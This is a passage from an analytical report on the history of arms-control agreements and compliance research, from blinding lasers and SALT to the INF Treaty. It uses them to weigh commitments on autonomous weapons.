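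China's state arms company Norinco was already offering its ZM-87 for sale and had shown it at an arms fair in the Philippines that spring. The sales leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as a major application. The weapon weighed 77 pounds and could cause permanent eye damage at two to three miles, according to The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns*. China had not said before the conference whether it would support a protocol, but during the talks it opposed a German compromise as too weak because it banned only ordering soldiers to blind people and would not cover a soldier who did so on his own initiative.

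The Pentagon stopped the LCMS on 5 October 1995, five weeks after ordering the prototypes and eight days before the parties adopted the protocol. Human Rights Watch had thought the new American policy was written to spare every existing programme, and judging by the wording alone, the group was probably right. The United States gave up a weapon it could have defended under the text. By the summer of 1996 there were also signs that Norinco had withdrawn the ZM-87 from the market. China consented to be bound in November 1998, according to VERA Files' *China outlaws of the sea*.

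Since then, there has been no publicly confirmed case of an army blinding enemy soldiers in battle with a weapon the protocol bans. Dazzlers, which are meant to blind people only temporarily, have spread instead. They remain lawful, although a laser that dazzles at one distance can permanently damage eyes at closer range.

In December 2015 the Chinese military's newspaper reported that China was updating its "home-made blinding laser weapons", according to a passage quoted on a laser-safety website. The website concluded that China appeared to be violating the protocol, but the passage doesn't establish a violation, because the protocol allows states to possess such weapons and the newspaper described no attack. RSIS (2018) described five Chinese laser guns as devices for dazzling soldiers or their equipment, though two had "blinding" in their names.

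China has used, or at least built, lasers that the ban does not cover. The War Zone's *No, China Hasn't Built A Laser Assault Rifle That Can 'Carbonize' People* (2018) noted reports that year that Chinese forces had aimed lasers at American pilots over East Africa and the South China Sea. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding part of a crew with a military-grade laser, and China said its sailors had used a speed detector and a pointer. If the Philippine account is right, the incident was hostile and dangerous, but the ban does not cover temporary blinding.

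### Whether lasers are a good precedent for AI weapons

Campaigners have relied on the laser protocol for more than a decade, and China models its proposed ban on it. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* used it in 2015 to argue that states can ban a weapon before it reaches the battlefield. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof replied in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015). She agreed that new regulation was needed but thought the comparison overlooked crucial differences.

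The first difference is timing. In 1995 the LCMS was a prototype, and by one estimate the United States had spent more than $400 million on such lasers without fully fielding one. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but armies now use weapons that choose their own targets, so a ban would no longer come before the weapon.

The second difference is in what the rule has to separate. Blinding lasers are meant to blind people, while range-finders and target markers are not, so the parties could ban that one effect and leave the rest of the technology alone. Autonomy is a way of choosing targets, and the same software could go into a missile, a gun or a swarm. But separating lasers was harder than it looks today. Human Rights Watch admitted in 1995 that some blinding lasers and ordinary range-finders differed little in their technical specifications,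 and proposed to tell them apart by function, mission and intent. The negotiators distinguished them with wording about design. Norway's objection in 2026 that design intent is hard to prove would apply to lasers as well, yet the protocol has held.

Commercial development helped the laser talks. Once Norinco was advertising its weapon and the LCMS was ready for manufacture, ministries that had been indifferent saw that blinding lasers would spread to many armies. The Pentagon said it cancelled the LCMS to try to stop the proliferation of a dangerous new weapon. A rich army loses from the spread of a cheap weapon that any opponent can buy, and attack drones are spreading in the same way. But the United States could give up lasers because its forces were not using them, whereas it now plans a command for autonomous weapons.

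### The draft treaty on weapons in space

In February 2008, China and Russia submitted a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus. The treaty would ban weapons "placed in outer space". A weapon counts as placed if it circles the Earth at least once, follows part of an orbit before leaving it, or stays somewhere in space. A missile that climbs from the ground, hits a satellite and falls back does none of these, so states could keep building and testing such missiles.

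The draft also forbids the use or threat of force against objects in space. That would cover shooting down another country's satellite with any weapon, including one fired from the ground. A 2014 revision defines force as deliberate damage to objects under other states' control, so it would not stop a state from destroying its own satellite.

China and Russia, the draft treaty's sponsors, have both destroyed their own satellites with ground-launched missiles. China destroyed an old weather satellite in January 2007, thirteen months before the draft was tabled, and left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Russia destroyed a dead Soviet satellite in November 2021, and the crew of the International Space Station had to take shelter. The draft treaty would not have prohibited either test.

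The United States, the draft's chief critic, has objected that it leaves out ground-launched missiles and lacks verification. The US record is mixed, since the country shot down one of its failing satellites with a ship-launched missile the month the draft appeared. The sponsors also had an argument for leaving the missiles out. Interceptors built for missile defence can reach satellites in low orbit, so a ban on ground-launched weapons would be hard to define and even harder to verify.

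A vote in December 2022 helps show how deliberate the omission was. The General Assembly called on states not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, and 155 states voted in favour. China and Russia, whose own draft left such tests unrestricted, were among the nine that voted against. Russia fairly complained that the United States had proposed the rule only after completing its own tests, but a state that wanted to protect satellites could have voted yes and asked for further limits.

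Even the part of the draft that seemed to require no sacrifice may require one. In July 2020 American and British officials accused Russia of firing a projectile from one of its satellites, which would make that satellite the kind of weapon the draft would ban. Russia said the satellite was for inspecting other spacecraft, and the draft provides no way to determine who was right.

### Good drafting or a small sacrifice

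The table compares the bans by features an analyst could have known when states first proposed or agreed to them. The entries on military value are judgments.

| Ban | Military value of what it covers | Existing programmes | Substitutes | Time limit | Breadth | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas shells, 1899 | Unproven | None ready | High explosive | None | Narrow | Both sides used gas from 1915 |
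| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Low | A few balloons | Artillery | Five years | Wide | Expired without a known breach |
| Bombing from the air, 1907 | Rising | Airships, early aeroplanes | None at long range | Until a conference that never met | Wide | Five great powers stayed out |
| Use of gas, 1925 | Medium to high | Several armies had gas | High explosive | None | Wide | Mostly kept where both sides had gas, broken against weaker opponents |
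| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | At least ten American, one Chinese on sale | Rifles, dazzlers | None | Narrow | No confirmed breach in battle |
| Weapons in orbit, 2008 draft | Uncertain | Few known | Ground-launched missiles, jamming | None | Narrow | Not adopted; both sponsors have tested the excluded missiles |

The breadth of a ban seems to affect how states escape it more than whether they do. Germany used the wording of a narrow ban to get around it once armies came to want what it covered, while the powers that wanted aircraft in 1907 understood how much a wide ban covered and did not join it. An analyst should therefore give more credit to a state that signs a wide ban on a weapon it is buying than to one that signs a narrow ban, but should also expect fewer such signatures.

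The laser protocol is the best case for good drafting. Its drafters closed the loophole about a weapon's sole purpose, its ban on transfers bound exporters, and the United States cancelled the LCMS, a weapon that the text might have allowed. But Human Rights Watch, which wanted the ban, concluded from its interviews that these lasers had very limited military use. They were heavy, unreliable and cost up to $100,000 each, and a soldier who could see an enemy well enough to blind him could usually shoot him. The order to cancel the LCMS also came before the protocol was adopted, so the United States had no legal duty to comply with it yet. The campaign for a ban and the upcoming conference probably explain the cancellation.

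The small sacrifice explains more of the table than the narrow wording does. Where the banned weapon was worth little, the ban held or quietly expired. Where its value rose, states broke the ban, declined to renew it or relied on what it left out. Six cases are too few to prove this, and the two features tend to occur together because governments write narrow bans when they want to protect something. A ban on a useful weapon that lasted because of its wording alone would be strong evidence against this explanation, but the table contains none. The 1925 protocol comes closest, but the enemy's ability to retaliate in kind seems to have mattered more than the text.

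A weapon's value also changes, so an analyst should ask what would make its substitute fail. An army could accept a ban on drones that search for individual people on their own, because a pilot with a video link can do the same job. If jamming became good enough to cut most of those links, the army would have to either stop the attacks or abandon the ban, and its government could be in the same position as Russia in 1907.

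## Earlier disputes over vague terms, refused definitions and unverified promises

Most armies could do without balloons and blinding lasers, but from 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union also made promises about weapons they owned, were building or badly wanted. Declassified papers show much of what the American side knew when it signed.

### The missile that nobody defined

On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement, which covered offensive weapons in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It froze the number of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) for five years. Article II forbade either side to convert launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones. The text, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), does not define either word.

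The Americans had wanted a definition because the SS-9, the heavy Soviet missile of the day, was the only one they thought might destroy American missiles in their silos. A week before the signing, Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger cabled the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, that Moscow itself listed the definition among the unsettled issues (Kissinger, 1972). A few days later Smith, in a *Backchannel Message* to Kissinger, judged the Soviets "unlikely to agree". He expected a joint statement on the size of silos and an American statement about missiles, and both were made.

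At the Moscow summit, Brezhnev seemed to offer more. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that he accepted "no significant increase" in the size of either silos or missiles, and wanted to define "significant" as a percentage. He wanted to avoid a separate American statement, asking, "What kind of an agreement would it be if it leads to interpretations?"

Negotiators dropped the limit on missiles within the week. In the talks that followed, the Soviets first proposed that silos not grow at all. The Americans accepted on 25 May, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, immediately asked to change the wording to "not substantially increased", which he presented as a concession. Kissinger answered that Gromyko was withdrawing from an agreed position. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations*, Kissinger proposed 10 to 15 per cent for silos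 and added that the Americans had "not insisted on the volume limitation" for missiles. A Soviet deputy prime minister, Leonid Smirnov, thought it inappropriate to be "over-specific" in such a big document.

The next day the Soviets accepted the figure for silos. The American delegation then read out its own definition of a heavy missile as any ICBM with a volume "significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM now operational". A second *Backchannel Message* from Smith (1972) shows that the delegation had prepared this wording three days earlier. The Soviet delegation made clear that it disagreed.

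By early 1975 the Soviet Union was replacing the SS-11, a light missile, with the SS-19, whose volume was about 50 per cent greater. When the Americans complained, the Soviets replied that the agreement limited launchers, not missiles, and that the two sides had settled the matter in 1972. A Pentagon paper of January 1976 summarised the dispute and concluded that the Soviet Union had broken neither Article II nor the limit on silos. Connor (1976), a White House aide, passed the paper on in *SALT Compliance* with President Ford's comment that it "may answer responsible critics".

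The silo limit helps to explain how such a missile could be lawful. The agreed statement allowed an increase of up to 15 per cent in the silo's "dimensions", without specifying whether that meant width, depth or volume. A silo 15 per cent wider and 15 per cent deeper has 52 per cent more volume (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52). A new missile can also fill more of its silo than the old one did. Negotiators closed the gap in the wording with the SALT II treaty of 1979, which limits the increase in a silo's internal volume to 32 per cent (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

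SALT II also defined a heavy missile as one bigger than the heaviest light missile either side had deployed by the date of signature. That missile was the SS-19, so the missile the Soviet Union wanted did not count as heavy. A briefing paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *NSC Meeting, 7/25/1975* (1975) calls Soviet agreement to a definition a "breakthrough", but the SS-19 was already in its silos by then.

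### What the refusal foretold

The Soviet refusal was a warning, but a weaker one than it appears in hindsight, because Soviet negotiators were secretive about most of their forces. Suppose the Americans had thought in 1972 that there was an even chance Moscow was building a much larger light missile. A government with that plan would almost certainly refuse a definition, say 95 times out of 100. If a secretive government without the plan would refuse 60 times out of 100, the refusal raises the probability of the plan only from 50 to 61 per cent. If a government without the plan would refuse only 20 times, the refusal raises the probability to 83 per cent.

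The figures are invented, but they show why an analyst should count the definitions a state accepts as well as those it refuses. In 1972 the Soviets accepted a number for silos, so a general dislike of numbers does not explain why they refused one for missiles. They may still have wanted to hide the size of their missiles, which satellites could measure less easily than silos. The change of wording on 25 May was stronger evidence of their plans, since a government with no plans to enlarge its silos had little reason to withdraw an offer not to enlarge them.

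Soviet negotiators also avoided a definition in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which they signed the same day. The treaty allowed new missile-defence radars at existing test ranges. The Americans listed the ranges they knew of, and the Soviets neither confirmed nor corrected the list. By late 1975 the Americans had found a new missile-defence radar in Kamchatka, a site not on their list. The radar's legality depended on whether Kamchatka had been a test range in 1972, a question the Soviet delegation had avoided.

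American officials knew before signing that the agreement did not limit the size of missiles. There is less evidence that they knew which missile would exploit the gap. In *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972), an estimate from that autumn, the CIA was "fairly confident" that a new small missile would carry a heavier payload than the SS-11, and expected the Soviets to put it in rebuilt SS-11 silos. The missile may have been the SS-17, another replacement for the SS-11. Either way, within months of the signing the U.S. government expected the Soviets to do what its own statement had asked them not to do. William Van Cleave, who had advised the delegation, told the U.S. Senate that Washington had treated the talks as a cooperative process, while Moscow treated them as a competition.

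Whether the SS-19 was a defection depends on which side's reading of the agreement one accepts. The Soviets held that the agreement did not address missiles. The Americans held that the SS-19 defeated the purpose of Article II, a reading the Soviets had rejected in advance. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a critical paper of 1978, argued that a purely legal defence of Soviet conduct could be self-defeating if it ignored the political context. That is a fair criticism of the agreement, but it does not make the deployment a breach. A statement that the other side rejects makes a reading known but creates no duty, and the same limit applies to the interpretive statements of 2026.

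Such a statement can still be useful. On 20 May 1972 the Americans withdrew their proposal to ban mobile ICBMs and declared that they would regard deployment as "inconsistent with the objectives" of the agreement. The Soviet Union developed and tested a mobile missile, but did not openly deploy a mobile ICBM until 1985, eight years after the agreement expired. The American warning may explain the delay, but engineering trouble may explain it equally well. CIA analysts thought the warning made deployment less likely.

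### The American rereading of the ABM Treaty

The United States later did something similar with the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against ballistic missiles. The treaty's main rule, according to NTI's *ABM Treaty*, allowed each side two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. Article V also banned developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

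The ABM Treaty was unclear about future weapons such as lasers. Article II defined a missile defence as a system to counter ballistic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Agreed Statement D, a separate text, provided that if either side created systems "based on other physical principles", the two governments would discuss specific limits on them. It did not make clear whether Article V's ban applied to such systems in the meantime.

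This mattered little until 1983, when Ronald Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for missile defences that included weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on new physical concepts. Harbour's *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* reports that the announcement caused a furor inside and outside the administration. Reagan was frank about the motive, and the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* quotes him explaining that the narrow interpretation "could interfere with and set us back".

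Supporters of the new reading, known as the broad interpretation, argued from the treaty's text. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) reasons that if Article II already covered future technologies, Agreed Statement D would be unnecessary. It adds that the drafters must have had only interceptors in mind, because Article V limits devices for rapidly reloading launchers but does not mention lasers, which could fire continuously.

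The reply to the first point is that Statement D begins by referring to the existing "obligation not to deploy", so its drafters assumed that the treaty already covered new systems and added a procedure for changing the rule. A paragraph about reloading would also naturally mention only things that can be reloaded. The word "currently" also favours the older reading because it implies that the list of components could change.

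The negotiating record supported the older reading, but not completely. The Federation of American Scientists reprints an American statement of January 1972 that a ban on developing mobile systems would rule out launchers and radars that were not permanently fixed. The Soviets agreed that there was a common understanding, but the exchange concerned launchers and radars, not lasers. In early 1987 several people who had worked on the treaty met Paul Nitze, who had also negotiated it and was then advising Reagan. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1987) notes that the others all agreed on the older reading. Nitze answered that the question was what the Russians had agreed to, and that he had found nothing in the record to make this clear for new technologies. He added that no one in 1972 had thought of mirrors in space.

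Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the record that year and found that it did not justify the broad interpretation. He also relied on what officials had told the Senate before it approved the treaty. He argued that a government cannot persuade its own legislature to accept one meaning and later adopt another. In 1988 the Senate wrote this principle into its approval of the next arms control treaty with Moscow.

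American conduct changed much less than the American position. According to Nitze in *Broad Interpretation*, the Pentagon had designed Delta 181, its next test in space, to comply with the older reading. In March 1987 he was still asking the SDI office which tests it wanted to run that the older reading would forbid. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes his complaint that information from the Pentagon had "trickled to zero". Congress then refused to pay for tests that went beyond the older reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993. An analyst who inferred from the broad interpretation that the United States was about to test weapons in space would have been wrong.

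The reinterpretation still caused diplomatic trouble. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviets proposed confining research to the laboratory, which the secretary of state, George Shultz, called a change to the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*. Nazarkin (2021), a former Soviet negotiator, recalls in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* that missile defence was the main reason the summit failed. Each side's view of the rule had followed its weapons programme, and Nazarkin points out that the two governments had swapped positions since 1964, when the Americans wanted to limit such defences.

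### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet Union broke one of the ABM Treaty's clearer provisions. A large radar that warns of an attack can also guide interceptors, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward. In 1983 American satellites found such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of miles from the nearest border and facing across thousands of miles of Soviet land.

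Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, a purpose the treaty exempted. The building's shape and direction made this hard to believe. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it. Soviet officials had apparently chosen the site because building in the far north would have cost more, not because they were preparing a national missile defence.

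So the American officials who inferred from the radar that Moscow planned to abandon the treaty were right about the breach but probably wrong about the reason for it. The clear rule did not prevent the breach, but it left the Soviets fewer excuses. Satellites could show where the radar stood and which way it faced, so the Soviets could dispute only its purpose, and they eventually gave up doing so.

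### A total ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, has almost the opposite design, with a very broad ban. Parties may never develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or peaceful purposes. The ban is not limited to a list of diseases, so a government cannot escape it by choosing a new germ.

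The convention has no inspectors, however. A party that suspects another of a violation may complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A British draft of 1969 would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the American and Soviet text that became the convention left this out. The United States could accept the omission because Nixon had renounced germ weapons in 1969. His officials thought them of little military use and expected nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

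The Soviet biological weapons programme grew after Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s the leadership set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The programme developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military cause in 1992, after a senior scientist had defected and described the programme.

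At signature, the best clue was what each government showed publicly. The United States destroyed its stocks and opened former weapons plants to visitors. The Soviet Union destroyed nothing in public and told a disarmament conference in 1975 that it had no such weapons. Its refusal of inspections was a poorer clue, because it did the same in nearly every negotiation until the mid-1980s. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, later wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, other governments may miss a violation or doubt a state that is complying.

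Suspicion was an unreliable substitute for inspection. In January 1984 Reagan reported to Congress on Soviet non-compliance. His officials were right that the Soviet Union had kept a biological weapons programme. But they also accused it of supplying the toxins in "yellow rain", a substance that had fallen on villages in South-East Asia, and scientists later found that much of the substance was bee droppings.

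### The pledge not to use nuclear weapons first

On 15 June 1982 Gromyko read the UN General Assembly a message in which Brezhnev promised that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. The promise took effect at once and required nothing of other states, but nobody could verify it. It suited the Soviet Union because the Warsaw Pact had larger conventional forces in Europe than NATO, whose strategy relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first.

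After German unification, researchers read the files of the East German army, which had trained with Soviet forces. The German defence ministry concluded from the files that the Warsaw Pact had prepared for early nuclear strikes in a war in Europe. The historian Beatrice Heuser, who also studied them, found that exercises after 1982 still included first use of nuclear weapons by the Pact.

The files can also be read more mildly. Most concern exercises, and armies rehearse many things their governments hope to avoid. The scenarios usually began with a NATO attack, and often had the Pact use nuclear weapons only when it believed NATO was about to. By the 1980s the Soviet general staff also hoped to win with conventional weapons and hold nuclear weapons in reserve. But a strike that pre-empts an expected one is still a first strike, and Brezhnev's pledge made no exception for it. The pledge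 probably described what the political leaders preferred but did little to change what the armies practised.

No war tested the Soviet Union's 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, so analysts could not judge whether it had been kept. Russia openly dropped the pledge in November 1993, when its conventional forces had become weaker than NATO's. A forecaster in 1982 could have anticipated that by asking which military advantage made the promise easy to make and what Moscow would do without it. A promise to keep humans in control of autonomous weapons in wartime is similarly hard to verify. Until there is a war, outsiders can check it only against plans, training and equipment.

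### Precise terms and an alleged violation

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had none of these weaknesses. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. Each side listed its missiles and destroyed them while the other's inspectors watched. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, most of them Soviet.

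In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The treaty was precise, but it had an exception that engineers could use. It allowed a state to test a sea-based or air-based missile to any range from a fixed launcher on land. In 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, said Russia had first flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then flown it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each set of tests could pass as legal on its own, but by his account they together produced a banned missile.

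Russia denied the charge and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed reporters and military attachés the missile's container and launcher. American officials stayed away because a static display could not prove the missile's range. Russia accused the United States of also breaching the treaty, mainly through missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia thought could fire cruise missiles. NATO governments backed the American finding, but Washington never published the flight data. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

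Later evidence favours the American account. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August, and that one missile had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is a party to the war, and Russia could have extended the missile's range after 2019. But increasing the range from 480 to 1,200 kilometres would have required a substantial redesign, so the simpler explanation is that the missile could always fly that far.

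The case is limited evidence about inspections for two reasons. The treaty's inspections ended in May 2001, and American officials dated the first tests to 2008, so the alleged cheating began after the inspectors had left. The accused government was also Russia's, whereas the Soviet Union had signed the treaty. The precise terms did change the form of the dispute. The Soviets never denied the size of the SS-19, because they could argue about the word "heavy". Russia could not argue about the meaning of a 500-kilometre limit, so it had to dispute the missile's range, and evidence could count against its denial.

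### Signs at signature and what followed

| Commitment | What an observer could see at signature | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, heavy missiles | Moscow refused a definition and rejected the American one | Larger missile within three years, no breach of the text |
| SALT I, mobile missiles | No agreed limit, only an American warning | Tests, but no open deployment before the agreement expired |
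| ABM Treaty, new technologies | Both sides left the question for later | American rereading after 13 years, no test beyond the older reading |
| ABM Treaty, radars | Clear rule with an exception for tracking objects in space | Soviet breach, admitted in 1989 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No inspectors, no visible Soviet destruction of stocks | Large secret programme |
| No-first-use pledge | No checks, and an advantage that made it cheap | Military plans in dispute, pledge dropped in 1993 |
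| INF Treaty | Precise terms, large unequal cuts, inspections with an end date | Listed missiles destroyed, alleged breach about 20 years later |

Of the warning signs, the refused definition best matched a particular outcome because it pointed to a particular weapon. The absence of inspectors showed only that cheating would be hard to detect. In the radar case, there was almost no sign of trouble at signing.

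These cases are also a biased sample, because historians and officials write about agreements that went wrong. An analyst who learns only from them will expect every undefined term to lead to betrayal. The Pentagon's 1976 paper helps correct this bias by listing the forgotten complaints. The Americans had raised five by then. On two of them, concerning concealment and the use of an air-defence radar to track missiles, the Soviets stopped or reduced the activity and the Americans closed the discussion. Another concerned new silos that might have been for missiles, and American intelligence concluded that they were for launch control. The Soviets had raised four complaints, including one about shelters that the Americans had put over their missile silos and said were for protection from the weather.

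The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 would have looked likely to fail by the same signs. It bans putting nuclear weapons in orbit but does not define outer space, and nobody inspects what a rocket carries. The Soviet Union tested a version of the SS-9 missile that could carry a warhead partway around the Earth before bringing it down, and the United States accepted that a flight of less than a full orbit did not break the ban. No state is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit since then. An analyst who wants to learn how much missing definitions or inspections matter would have to count treaties like this one along with the failures.

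## What comparative studies say about which commitments are kept

Political scientists have tried to count both the commitments that states kept and those they broke. Their studies cover currency rules, oil pollution and prisoners of war as well as weapons. None includes a commitment on AI weapons, so an analyst has to judge how much each subject has in common with them.

### Whether good compliance is good news

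International lawyers often say that nearly all states keep nearly all their obligations. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, point out that nobody could prove or disprove this. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They still assume that states tend to comply, because ministries follow rules by routine and governments rarely sign treaties that do not suit them. They attribute most apparent violations to ambiguous wording, a lack of means to carry out the promise, or the time that large changes take. Because they consider deliberate cheating rare, they think clarification and technical help do more good than punishment.

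In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was high but doubted that it showed much. They imagined a school board member who hears few wrong notes at concerts in two districts, though one has cut rehearsals by three-quarters, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states tend to sign treaties they can keep. A fair comparison would therefore have to allow for a treaty's "depth of cooperation", or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

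A simple model shows why deep treaties should be harder to keep. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. Either can gain by cheating, and the other can punish it by raising tariffs again for some time. A cut of 5 per cent holds if cheating is punished for two periods. Larger cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. Even a permanent return to high tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on invented payoffs, but the pattern should hold wherever each side would like to cheat while the other complies.

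Cold War arms control fits the argument fairly well. SALT I froze missile launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. SALT II would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Neither agreement provided for punishment or needed much of it.

The INF Treaty and START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, are harder to explain because they required deep cuts without providing for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system, whose behaviour would be the basis for comparison, was disappearing. This is reasonable for START, signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. It is less convincing for the INF Treaty, signed in 1987, when few people expected a collapse. Both treaties also had intrusive inspections, so deep cuts may depend more on good information than on the threat of punishment.

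The two schools disagree about motives too. Downs and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty, which took effect in 1923 and limited the size of warships. Japan built the cruiser Atago 20 per cent heavier than it announced, which confusion about the wording cannot explain. Their American example is less clear. The carriers Lexington and Saratoga weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, but the US Navy relied on a clause that let states add 3,000 tons of protection to existing ships. The Americans exploited ambiguous wording in their own interest, so both ambiguity and self-interest help explain the breach.

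A government's clean record should therefore count for little until an analyst knows what its commitments required. If a delegate says the country has never broken an arms treaty, the useful follow-up question is which of those treaties made its forces give up something they wanted.

### Whether signing changes anything

The best-known test of this problem is a 2000 study by the political scientist Beth Simmons of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Members that accept the article promise to let their residents buy foreign currency for ordinary payments abroad, such as paying for imports. Simmons found that states that had accepted it were up to 27 per cent less likely to restrict such payments than those that had not.

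Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26 per cent of the yearly observations and other states in 76 per cent. But among the states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before signature. By then their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already signed. This was partly because the Fund usually urged a government to accept the article only after the government had removed most of its restrictions. When von Stein modelled the decision to sign together with later behaviour, allowing for unmeasured influences on both, the legal commitment seemed to have little effect of its own. On this view, the treaty mainly screens for states that are already likely to comply.

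Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can do both at once and that von Stein's method relied on strong statistical assumptions. When they matched signatories with similar states that had not signed, they found a sizeable effect, close to the original one. The exchange did not settle how much the commitment mattered, because the answer varied with the method.

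An analyst who only wants to predict conduct can partly set this dispute aside, because a state that has already stopped doing what a rule forbids will probably comply whether or not the rule constrains it. The dispute matters much more to a diplomat deciding whether to press a reluctant state to sign. If treaties mainly screen for states that would comply anyway, a state that signs under pressure will comply less than those that volunteered, and their good record will be a poor guide to its conduct.

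The most useful evidence under either reading is what a state did in the few years before it made the commitment. In one small example, the United States cancelled a blinding laser just before the 1995 protocol. For AI weapons, an analyst would look for programmes a government has already stopped or rules it has already imposed on its own forces.

Research on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same difficulty, but more severely. India, Israel and Pakistan wanted nuclear weapons and never joined, so members would look more restrained than outsiders even if the treaty had no effect. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports a tally of 13 quantitative studies, of which six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

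Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who compiled the tally, tried to correct for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used the other treaties each state had joined to estimate its readiness to accept such commitments, then compared states with similar readiness. Members of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The correction works only if a state's general readiness to join treaties captures its private reasons for joining the NPT, which nobody can check. Almost every state is now a member, so few outsiders remain for comparison. CSIS asks in its subtitle whether the question is "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that the data may be unable to answer it.

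### Firm and flexible wording

Vague provisions may have a poor compliance record simply because negotiators use vague wording for the subjects they disagree about. Comparing vague and firm provisions in an ordinary treaty therefore mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of the disagreement.

Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, studied an unusual text that largely avoids this problem because states had almost no chance to water down the provisions they disliked. The Paris Principles of 1991 are non-binding recommendations on how a country should design its national human rights institution, such as a commission that hears complaints. Some recommendations are firm, while others are vague or come with options and caveats. Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards appeared in the institutions of 107 countries.

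Countries were more likely to adopt a safeguard when the principles recommended it firmly, as Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research, also reports. Authoritarian governments also followed the firm provisions closely, but tended to ignore or reinterpret the flexible ones. This suggests that a voluntary text can influence governments if its wording is firm, which is relevant to the American preference for a non-binding document.

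The result supports only limited conclusions. A government can set up a human rights commission with all the recommended safeguards and then underfund it, so the study measures design more than conduct. Following the Paris Principles doesn't require a state to give up weapons, so the result may not carry over to arms control. The category of flexible language also combines vagueness with options and caveats, which may have different effects.

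Chayes and Chayes also warn that "precision generates loopholes". When a rule lists forbidden things, a lawyer can argue that anything missing from the list is allowed, as German lawyers did with gas. But a firm rule need not be detailed. "States must never use toxic chemicals as weapons" is firm and broad, while a list of twenty banned gases that states "should seek to avoid" is detailed and weak. An analyst should therefore assess separately how strongly a proposed text binds states and how much it covers.

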